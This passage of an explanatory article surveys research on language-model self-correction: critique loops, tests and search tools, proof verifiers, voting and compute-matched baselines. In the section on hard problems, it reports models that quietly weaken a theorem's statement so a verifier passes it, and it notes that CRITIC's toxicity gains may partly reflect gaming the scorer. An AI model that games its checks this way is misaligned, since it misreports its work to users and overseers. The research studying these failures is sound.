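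To find out which tasks benefit, the researchers had two other models rate BBEH's 23 tasks for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning it requires. They compared the ratings with the average gain using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16.2 points, and counting objects gained 10.1. Recommending a film, which was rated low on both, lost 4.3. However, naming geometric shapes lost 2.1 points despite a high rating for reasoning. Starting accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain, so the pattern does not simply reflect how much room each task had to improve.

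### When revision replaces everything

In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain target words and away from others. When given the chance to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The researchers call this over-revision, since the model replaced good clues as well as bad ones. No clue is simply correct, so the model had no definite criterion for keeping one.

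Frequent revision alone does not explain the loss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 2.1% of its moves in Hangman. Small score differences in these games also call for caution, because Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 between the two conditions even though it changed none of its guesses.

### What the 2026 gains leave unexplained

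*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* does not compare the self-correction loop with a simpler method that uses the same inference compute. The corrected answer took two or three calls to the model instead of one, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

The revision prompt may also have helped by inviting the model to write out its working. On the open BBEH questions, the first prompt called the model a "short-answer engine" and asked for the exact word or number, while the revision prompt told it to go straight to the reasoning and then the answer. The researchers checked that the revision prompt added no new information about the task, but a model that had first answered without working could benefit from the invitation even if its criticism was worthless. The benefit would be largest on tasks that require a lot of reasoning, so the correlation with reasoning is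 weak evidence that the model was finding its own errors.

The satisfiability result is harder to explain without self-correction. Mistral Large solved only about a third of the formulas at first, yet it kept 94% of its correct solutions and repaired half of the incorrect ones. A model that merely tried again would probably have lost more of the correct solutions, so Mistral Large must have done some checking.

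*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods, using about 100 questions from each test. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores by 1 to 22 points on all six tests where it was used. A version of Reflexion without its usual tools lowered scores by 10 to 19 points on five of the same six. General statements about whether self-correction works omit these differences between loops.

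The largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7%, was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA normally gives four options, so guessing would score 25%. The starting score was lower than that, which suggests a problem with the first prompt, the answer format or the marking. The loop may have fixed that problem rather than improved the models' reasoning.

Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and damage separately. With Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 52.1% of wrong answers on HotpotQA and damaged 6.7% of right ones, which they present as effective correction with little misjudgment. But Claude had started at 88.3% on that test, so at those rates it would gain 6.1 points and lose 5.9. On GPQA, where it had started at 32.3%, the rates measured there imply a gain of about 19 points. These calculations are rough, because the original answers came from several models and Claude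 might treat its own differently. They do show that a critic can repair half of all errors and still add almost nothing to the score of a model that makes few errors.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than answering

In a satisfiability problem, the model must give each variable the value true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Here is a small one:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

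Setting all three variables to true fails because the last clause requires x₂ or x₃ to be false. Changing x₂ to false satisfies all three clauses. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, more than a million for 20 variables, and no known method finds a solution quickly for every formula. Checking a proposed assignment takes one simple pass through the clauses to confirm that each has a true entry, and a failed check shows which clause is unsatisfied.

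This answers the puzzle that Huang and colleagues posed. A model may fail to solve a problem at first and still recognise what is wrong with its answer, because finding an answer and checking it take different amounts of work. Kamoi and colleagues give other examples. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check the result by doing the calculation. A model can likewise check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time.

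Checking a factual answer usually requires the same knowledge as producing it. If a model gives the wrong birth year for a little-known composer because it never learned the right one, it also lacks the fact it needs to check its answer.

A critic can also repeat the original mistake. In the gift-bag problem, a model that takes "per invited guest" to mean "per guest who comes" will calculate 12 × 0.75 = 9. If it reads the problem the same way when it reviews the answer, every step will look correct. Checking the arithmetic would catch a multiplication error but not the misreading.

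A small model may be unable to explain its error even when it is given the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic. They showed each model its own failed reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. The researchers retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall, yet it rose by only 4.4 points on average. Many hints were too general, contradicted themselves or had no useful content. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

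Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails even when shown the answer is unlikely to succeed without it. That is reasonable for these models, but the test also requires them to give useful advice while hiding the solution, which ordinary revision doesn't. Some runs allowed as few as 256 tokens, which may have cut off reasoning models before they finished. The results also don't carry over to large models. Claude Opus 4.1 revised its answers almost perfectly when Lee and colleagues told it which checklist items it had failed.

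### The same error in the user's message and the model's answer

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model replied. In the other, the test inserted the wrong answer into the model's own reply, and the model continued from there.

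Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the correct answer when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the correct answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 64.5%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was also 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

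The two conditions differ both in whose error it appears to be and in where the model is in the conversation. A message from the user starts a new turn, while a wrong answer in the model's own reply leaves the model in the middle of a turn that looks nearly finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A critique-and-revise loop also starts a new turn and explicitly asks for errors, so it probably avoids much of this problem. Because the blind spot measures how rarely a model corrects itself unprompted, it does not by itself explain why Huang and colleagues' loops failed.

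Planted errors are also easier to recognise than many real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to correct the errors they caught, but had left them in their own answers. The other errors may have come from missing knowledge or from some other failure of checking.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no change to the weights. The model had to continue from that word, and it often reconsidered the answer. This shows that the model already had much of the ability to correct these errors. The benchmark could not test whether "Wait" would help in ordinary use, because it contained only wrong answers and so, as with oracle feedback, the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

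Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is not a prompting method, but the result supports the explanation that ordinary training gives models little practice in correcting themselves.

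### Models that check before they answer

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their long working often includes doubts, recalculations and changes of approach, so much of their self-correction happens before they give an answer. Qwen3-14B allows a direct comparison because the same weights can run with or without this working. The model recovered from 11.7% of the planted errors without the working and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without working raised its recovery rate to 86.8%.

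A self-critique loop around a reasoning model therefore starts from an answer the model has already checked. The model is more likely to have fixed its easy mistakes, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones it cannot detect. More of its first answers are also correct, so revision can make more of them wrong. Gemini Pro's small gains fit this account. Tie and colleagues also found little improvement in DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its developer trained it partly on another reasoning model's output.

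In some experiments, self-critique made reasoning models less accurate. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on five tests of puzzles and mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but fell for the reasoning models o3-mini (from 73% to 70%) and DeepSeek-R1 (from 69% to 61%). DeepSeek-R1 still improved on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where it corrected six wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones.

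DeepSeek-R1's largest loss was on the Game of 24, where accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. The round repaired 5.1% of the answers and damaged 37.8%, even though the answers are easy to check. Either the model did not check them, or something else in the loop went wrong. Another result from the same set suggests the second explanation. A different method, which used a checklist, took o3-mini from 86.7% to 0% on this game. A model does not lose all ability to do arithmetic between rounds, so the likely cause is an answer in the wrong format or a fault in the marking. A milder version of the same fault could account for some of DeepSeek-R1's loss.

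Rahmani and colleagues compared these loops with their own method, which does not ask for criticism. The model first restates the task in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, and then uses this description to answer again. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. A clearer statement of the problem can apparently improve a second attempt even when nobody has identified an error in the first. DeepSeek-R1 may have gained much less because its reasoning already included some of that analysis.

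## Loops that check answers with tests, tools or verifiers

A model that critiques its own answer by rereading the same text gets no new information. A loop can add information by running the model's program, looking up its claims or comparing its output with examples given in the task. Unlike oracle feedback, this external feedback would also be available to a user.

Its effect appears in the repair rate r and the damage rate d. Suppose that the harness asks for a revision only when a check fails. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and s the share of those that the revision repairs. Let f be the share of right answers that the check wrongly rejects, and h the share of those that the revision spoils. Then

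r = c × s and d = f × h

If c = 0.7, s = 0.5, f = 0.05 and h = 0.3, then r is 0.35 and d is 0.015, so a model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 7 points and loses 1.2. In the early experiments on self-correction, models revised well once they had reliable criticism, so unaided loops probably fail mainly because of poor c and f. A check that draws on outside information can improve both.

### Program tests and written lessons

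*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives a model several attempts at the same task. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator judges the attempt. After a failure, another model call turns the record of the attempt into a short lesson, which the harness adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The harness keeps only the last one to three lessons so that the prompt doesn't grow too long.

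In one of their examples, from a household text game called ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, next to a lamp, but carried it to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. In its lesson, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there first next time. Its second attempt at the task succeeded.

The agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks over repeated attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted without lessons. The check was legitimate because the game signals when a task is complete. A simple rule ended attempts that were going nowhere, such as those with more than 30 actions. But the lesson about the lamp applied to only one room, and it helped because the game put everything back in the same place. A user who gets only one attempt would gain nothing from it. On WebShop, a simulated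 online shop, the lessons did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts without improvement.

For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests, and the harness runs the model's program on them. The model also supplies the expected results, so the only outside information is how the program actually behaves. This method raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%.

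Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with the full loop. With tests but no written explanation of the failure, it stayed at 60%. With explanations but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was correct and kept editing it. Each 8-point difference is four problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance.

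The loop lowered the score on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, from 80.1% to 77.1%. The model wrote its own tests, and 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop submitted these wrong programs as finished. It also sent correct programs back for changes, since 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct.

A wrong program can pass its tests when the model that wrote both misunderstood the task. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the model overlooks the word "distinct". Its program sorts the list and returns the second number from the top. The program passes the model's tests, which use lists such as 1, 2, 3, but returns 3 instead of 2 for the list 3, 3, 2. More tests by the same model will not help unless one happens to contain a repeated number.

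### Search results and error messages

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model use a tool while it criticises its answer. For factual questions, the model writes a search query, and the harness runs it on Google and returns up to 400 characters from the top page. The model can search several times before it writes its criticism and a new answer. The loop ends after three corrections, or earlier if the answer stops changing.

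Gou and colleagues measured what the search contributed by running the same loop with evidence the model invented. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the reference answers on 500 questions from each of three tests.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with working | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Criticism without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
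| Criticism with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Search while answering, no criticism | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Vote over ten answers, no search | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |

Search accounts for most of the gain on AmbigNQ and nearly all of it on HotpotQA. Criticism added little on HotpotQA, where a model that searched while composing its answer did almost as well as one that searched after a first draft. But on AmbigNQ, searching after a first draft scored 10 points higher. On TriviaQA, a simple vote among several answers did as well as the full procedure of search and criticism.

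An error message gives a model less information than a search result does. For each GSM8K school math problem, ChatGPT wrote a Python program, and the harness returned either the error message or the computed value. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2%, but it also rose to 77.0% when Gou and colleagues withheld the interpreter's output. Running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, such as a negative number of apples, but the output looks normal if the program runs without errors and answers a different question. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, depended more on the interpreter, gaining 2.1 points with it and losing 1.8 without it.

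### Example pairs as tests in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which each task comes with its own tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values, usually shown as colours. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle follows a different rule. At least two untrained volunteers solved each puzzle.

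The example pairs are a fair check because the puzzle provides them, and a rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. Only the output for the new input is hidden, and a loop that checked answers against it would be using oracle feedback.

Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same form:

```
             input     output

Example 1    1 0       0 1
             0 0       0 0

Example 2    1 2       2 1
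             0 0       0 0

New input    3 0        ?
             4 0
```

Suppose the model first writes a program that rotates the grid a quarter turn clockwise. The harness runs the program on both examples. The program reproduces the first output, but on the second example it gives 0 1 in the top row and 0 2 in the bottom row. The harness adds the expected and actual grids to the prompt, and the model revises its program to mirror the grid from left to right. The new program fits both examples, so the harness runs it on the new input and submits the result, which has 0 3 in the top row and 0 4 in the bottom row.

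If the loop had checked only the first example, the rotation would have passed and the loop would have submitted 4 3 over 0 0. A program that stored the example outputs would also pass every check, but it would produce nothing useful for a new input. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a correct program, and the check is stronger when the example pairs rule out more wrong rules.

Several entrants to the 2025 ARC Prize competition built loops of this type. Eric Pang's and Jeremy Berman's loops both generate many candidate solutions, check them against each puzzle's examples and use the results to write better ones. Pang's candidates are Python programs, and his loop saves useful pieces of code for later puzzles. Berman's candidates are instructions in plain language.

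In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported that it had verified a harness from Poetiq. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task alone and 54% at about $31 per task inside the harness. On a set of 120 tasks, the harness would solve about 28 more, far more than chance would produce. The cost per task rose 38-fold, and each additional solved task cost about $130. According to ARC Prize, Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task.

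Training data may have contributed to both Gemini scores. While verifying Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, called the grid values by the benchmark's usual colours, although the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. ARC puzzles were probably well represented in the model's training data. A harness can exploit such knowledge, but Chollet and colleagues think it cannot make up for its absence.

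Single models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so a newer model can surpass the results of an expensive loop within months. These scores show that the loop's advantage was temporary, but not that the loop was useless for Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer models have different weights.

### A strict verifier for Olympiad proofs

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no examples to run. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used a model as the checker instead. They worked on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that requires complete proofs. The procedure runs as follows:

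1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer, and tells the model to present partial results if it cannot finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its own solution.
3. In a verifier prompt, the model goes through the solution step by step and lists every problem it finds.
4. An optional further call removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the procedure returns to step 3.
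6. The program accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The verifier prompt instructs the model not to repair anything and to distinguish critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error is a false statement or a broken inference, and the verifier must ignore every later step that depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier assumes such a step is true and continues, so that a missing detail doesn't keep it from finding a worse mistake later.

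The pipeline solved the same five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7%, although five sixths is 83.3%; their figure would match 36 of the contest's 42 points. For comparison, they cite MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. It had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best for human graders. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

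This is still intrinsic self-correction, since the same model solves and verifies without any tools. Its success is surprising given the earlier failures on school mathematics. It may be partly because a written proof exposes every step to inspection, unlike a bare answer. Another part of the explanation is the extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them up on the first draft. The second step gave it a fresh allowance, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement there, before the verifier had found anything.

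The comparison is open to objections. In the first experiments with Gemini, the prompts for two problems included hints, one to use induction and the other to use analytic geometry. Huang and Yang later solved both problems without the hints, using more computation, which largely answers that objection. The effect of selecting successful runs is harder to assess because they ran the whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem without stating the number. Readers therefore can't calculate the chance that a single run succeeds or compare the total computation with that of 32 plain attempts.

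They also offer the published proofs as the main evidence of correctness, whereas human graders marked MathArena's baseline. AI systems could be officially marked that year. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Google DeepMind's entry received official certification, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

A later test avoids most of these problems. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5% and the plain model 57.7%, which would have placed them 3rd and 92nd among 434 human contestants. Because an outside group ran and graded the test, it is much better evidence that the pipeline works, but it doesn't show how much of the 37-point gain a simpler use of the same computation would have achieved.

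Huang and Yang did not measure how often their verifier was wrong, but they observed that it seldom missed a critical error and that another run would probably catch one it had missed. If each of the five checks independently missed a given error one time in five, the error would pass all of them about three times in 10,000. But five runs of one model with one prompt are not independent, and the low temperature used for Gemini makes them more alike, so an error the model tends to overlook could pass every time.

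### Accepted proofs in research mathematics

More recent systems apply the same cycle to research problems, and for two of them experts have judged what the verifier accepted. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which generates, verifies and revises proofs in natural language. In February 2026 the team tried it on FirstProof, a set of ten questions that had arisen in professional mathematicians' work and whose solutions were not yet public.

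Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the Aletheia agent with different underlying models. Both versions submitted proofs for the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. For each of the six, a majority of the experts consulted judged the better of the two proofs correct, though the vote on one problem was five to two.

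The verifier looks less reliable when all the submissions are counted. Of the twelve proofs that passed the system's checks, experts judged eight correct, disagreed on one and found flaws in three. Google's team used its own mathematical expertise, which many users would not have, to choose the better proof of each pair. It also organised the evaluation, and some of the experts had ties to the company.

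One of the faulty proofs, Version A's for the seventh problem, relied on the Euler characteristic of a geometric space being even. It derived this from a rule that holds for spaces satisfying a finiteness condition, but did not show that the space in question satisfied it. In a final check, Gemini 3 Deep Think had marked the proof as fixable and rewritten it, but the error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes agents that work in ordinary language as prone to such gaps, particularly when they judge their own long proofs.

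In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) test an open-source system on 18 research projects without known solutions, contributed by seven experts. QED solved five of them. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, it generated 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and the experts agreed with every acceptance.

Zero errors in QED's 17 accepted proofs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, even if the proofs count as independent. The difference from Aletheia, which had three errors in twelve accepted proofs, could also be luck. If three errors were spread at random among all 29 accepted proofs, all three would be among Aletheia's twelve about 6% of the time. A verifier can also reach a low error rate by rejecting nearly everything, and the result doesn't show how many of QED's 197 rejected candidates were sound.

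QED's design addresses faults that An and colleagues had seen in simpler loops. A model that wrote and checked a proof in the same session tended to accept its own reasoning, so QED's verifier receives only the problem and the finished proof. Models also cited theorems that did not exist, or skipped the hardest step with a phrase such as "clearly, X holds". QED therefore checks the citations and the overall structure before the individual steps.

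When a check fails on a harder problem, another component decides whether to repair the proof, change its plan or try a completely new approach. Without this component, models tended to abandon a sound plan at the first difficult step.

### Why hard problems need better checkers

The same verifier is less trustworthy on harder problems. Let a be the share of candidates that are right, p the share of right ones that it accepts, and q the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Among accepted candidates, the share that is right is

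ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right proofs (p = 0.9) and 2% of wrong ones (q = 0.02). If half of the candidates are right, about 98% of the accepted ones are right. If only one candidate in a hundred is right, the figure falls to 31%, because more wrong proofs than right ones pass. A loop that keeps trying until something passes will therefore return more false successes on problems where right proofs are rare, which are also the ones where users are least able to spot errors.

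Revision can make this worse, because the model can now see the errors the checker reported and may get rid of the error reports without solving the problem. An and colleagues saw models make a theorem easier by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or proving only a special case, while presenting it as the original. The resulting proof could be valid, so a verifier that checked only the logic would pass it. QED compares the problem statement word by word with the original to prevent this. An and colleagues don't report how often models did this.

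A similar doubt applies to one of CRITIC's largest gains. Gou and colleagues used Perspective, a program that scores the toxicity of text, to criticise ChatGPT's continuations of short passages. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 19% to 4%, but rose slightly when the model criticised its output without Perspective. However, Perspective also produced the final scores. The model may have written less offensive text, or partly learned from the feedback which wordings Perspective rates as harmless. Scores from human readers or a different program could have distinguished these explanations.

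Formal proof closes part of the gap in mathematics. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every inference, so plausible wording cannot hide an invalid step. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a harness built on a DeepSeek model that translates research-level theorems and their proofs into checkable form. The harness completed the verification of three results in theoretical computer science from a collection OpenAI published in October 2026. The check covers only the formal version of the theorem. If the translation drops a condition or weakens the claim, the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a person or a model still has to compare the formal theorem with the original.

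## How much of the gain is extra computation

Self-Refine calls the model seven times when it runs three rounds of criticism. A user could instead ask the same question seven times and keep the most common answer. This is a compute-matched baseline, a simpler method that gets the same inference compute as the loop. If the baseline works as well as the loop, the criticism has added nothing, even if the last draft is better than the first.

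Other conditions have to match too. *ODSA* (2026) uses the same model, sampling settings, reasoning effort and program for reading the answer for every method, and varies the number of attempts or rounds so that each method uses the same amount of computation per problem. The methods also need the same information, because a loop with oracle feedback would beat a vote without it for reasons unrelated to criticism.

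Whether loops or voting performs better can depend on how the tester measures the resources each uses. Counting only the tokens a model writes favours loops, because it leaves out the drafts and criticisms a loop has to reread, while a vote sends only the question. Measuring waiting time favours voting, because separate attempts can run at once, while rounds of revision have to run in sequence.

### Voting, selecting and pass@k

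Self-consistency, or majority voting, samples several answers at a temperature above zero, each with its own reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-n samples n answers and uses a verifier to choose one. In *Learning to Refine* (2025), the verifier is a separate model that scores answers, but some designers use the answering model itself to choose.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

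pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts is correct 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. The user receives a right answer that often only if something can pick it out from the five. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the harness returns the first accepted answer, the user receives a right answer about 69% of the time.

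The 83% also depends on the model having the same chance of solving every question. A model that always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the others also averages 30% on one attempt, but five attempts don't raise its score. Most benchmarks fall somewhere between these cases.

Voting needs no verifier. With two possible answers, a five-way vote is right when at least three attempts are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which for five attempts at 60% comes to

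10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The same calculation for a question the model gets right 40% of the time gives 32%. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. If a test has equal numbers of questions the model gets right 60% and 40% of the time, its average score stays at 50%.

When many answers are possible, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win a vote. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of different numbers, voting can usually select the right answer. If the model misreads the question and gives the same wrong number 40% of the time, adding votes makes that number more likely to win.

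### Code repair against fresh programs

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of loops at equal computation. The researchers had models write programs, ran the tests supplied with each task, and asked the models to explain and repair any failures. They compared this with generating the same number of programs in fresh attempts. They counted a task as solved if any program passed, a measure called pass@k. The same tests both selected the successful program and determined the score, so they were a perfect verifier for both methods.

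Repairing programs gained little over writing the same number of fresh ones. On APPS, a set of programming problems that includes competition tasks, GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. In GPT-4's best setting on APPS, its pass rate was 8% higher, in relative terms, than with fresh sampling. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally, and only with many drafts.

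Repairs of one draft all start from the same approach, which may be wrong, while a new draft can use a different one. Olausson and colleagues also found that repairs succeeded more often on easier tasks, where a fresh attempt was likely to succeed anyway.

GPT-4 repaired programs much more successfully when it had better explanations of their faults. When human programmers explained the faults in 40 of its failed programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the humans' 80. Measuring computation by the number of programs favoured repair because it left out the tokens used to write explanations, but the overall trends were the same when the researchers counted tokens.

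These models are now several generations old, and the tests were unusually complete. Few real software projects fully test every small piece of code.

### Criticism against a vote

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared each of seven prompting methods with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For each question he drew 16 answers and used subsets of them to calculate how a vote would score at any token count up to the total for all 16. The table gives accuracy in percent for Self-Refine with three rounds.

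| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine used five to six times as many tokens as a single answer, but its accuracy did not change in five of the six rows. The simplest explanation is that the models kept nearly all their answers, much as ChatGPT did on math problems in the original Self-Refine experiments.

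No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after Mirzaei corrected for making 36 comparisons. He also ran each random method only once, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than his intervals.

His comparison of best-of-n with voting is cleaner because both used the same eight answers. The 3B model scored 52.0% on MATH-500 when it chose the answer it judged best and 69.3% when a program counted votes. The 7B model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest model chose the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time, so its choice depended more on position than on quality.

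A loop can stop working unnoticed. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. In another of Mirzaei's results, the 1.5B model judged all its answers right, so Reflexion never retried and gave only one answer per question.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) tested other open models and also found that extra rounds of Self-Refine improved results little for the computation they used, and almost not at all with the weakest model. Neither result should be extended to large reasoning models. Both also come from mathematics tests with short answers, which a program can easily count. Voting helps little with essays or long programs, because no two attempts match.

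### Opposite results on harder problems

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with larger models. They compared a vote among separate attempts with a sequence in which the model continued from its earlier reasoning and looked for gaps and errors. The models included the reasoning models gpt-oss 20B and 120B. The sequence did better in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

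The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where six steps of revision by Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% and six separate attempts scored 30.0%, a difference of 14 problems out of 30, which is too large to attribute to chance. But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than gpt-oss 120B had needed in Epoch AI's tests on GPQA-Diamond, so the limit probably cut off many separate attempts before they reached an answer. Each revision step could continue from where the previous one stopped, so part of the advantage of revision may come from having room to finish.

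Sharma and Chopra matched the token limits in these tests, but not the number of tokens used. In a further test with Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, they forced both methods to use their full budgets, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The sequential method still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. Unequal token use therefore doesn't explain the lead in that test, though unfinished attempts still might.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested much longer runs on competitive programming. With 160,000 tokens, a reasoning model that repeatedly checked and refined one solution scored about 0.49, compared with about 0.45 for separate attempts. The best results came from running up to 16 separate sequences of 16 rounds each. The developers had trained the model by reinforcement learning, apparently on the whole procedure, which may partly explain its skill at revision. The result is still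 good evidence that revision can be a better use of tokens than separate attempts for a capable model on long problems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of larger budgets

The largest study of this question, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), varied how much computation the models could use. It reported results for 12 models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all 12 models. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

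The main experiment used three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench sets 86 tasks to carry out through a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks for changes to real software projects, and the study used 100 of its tasks.
- FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics, and the study used 12 public problems.
- HLE supplied 100 questions, without the multiple-choice ones, which a model could solve by trying each option.
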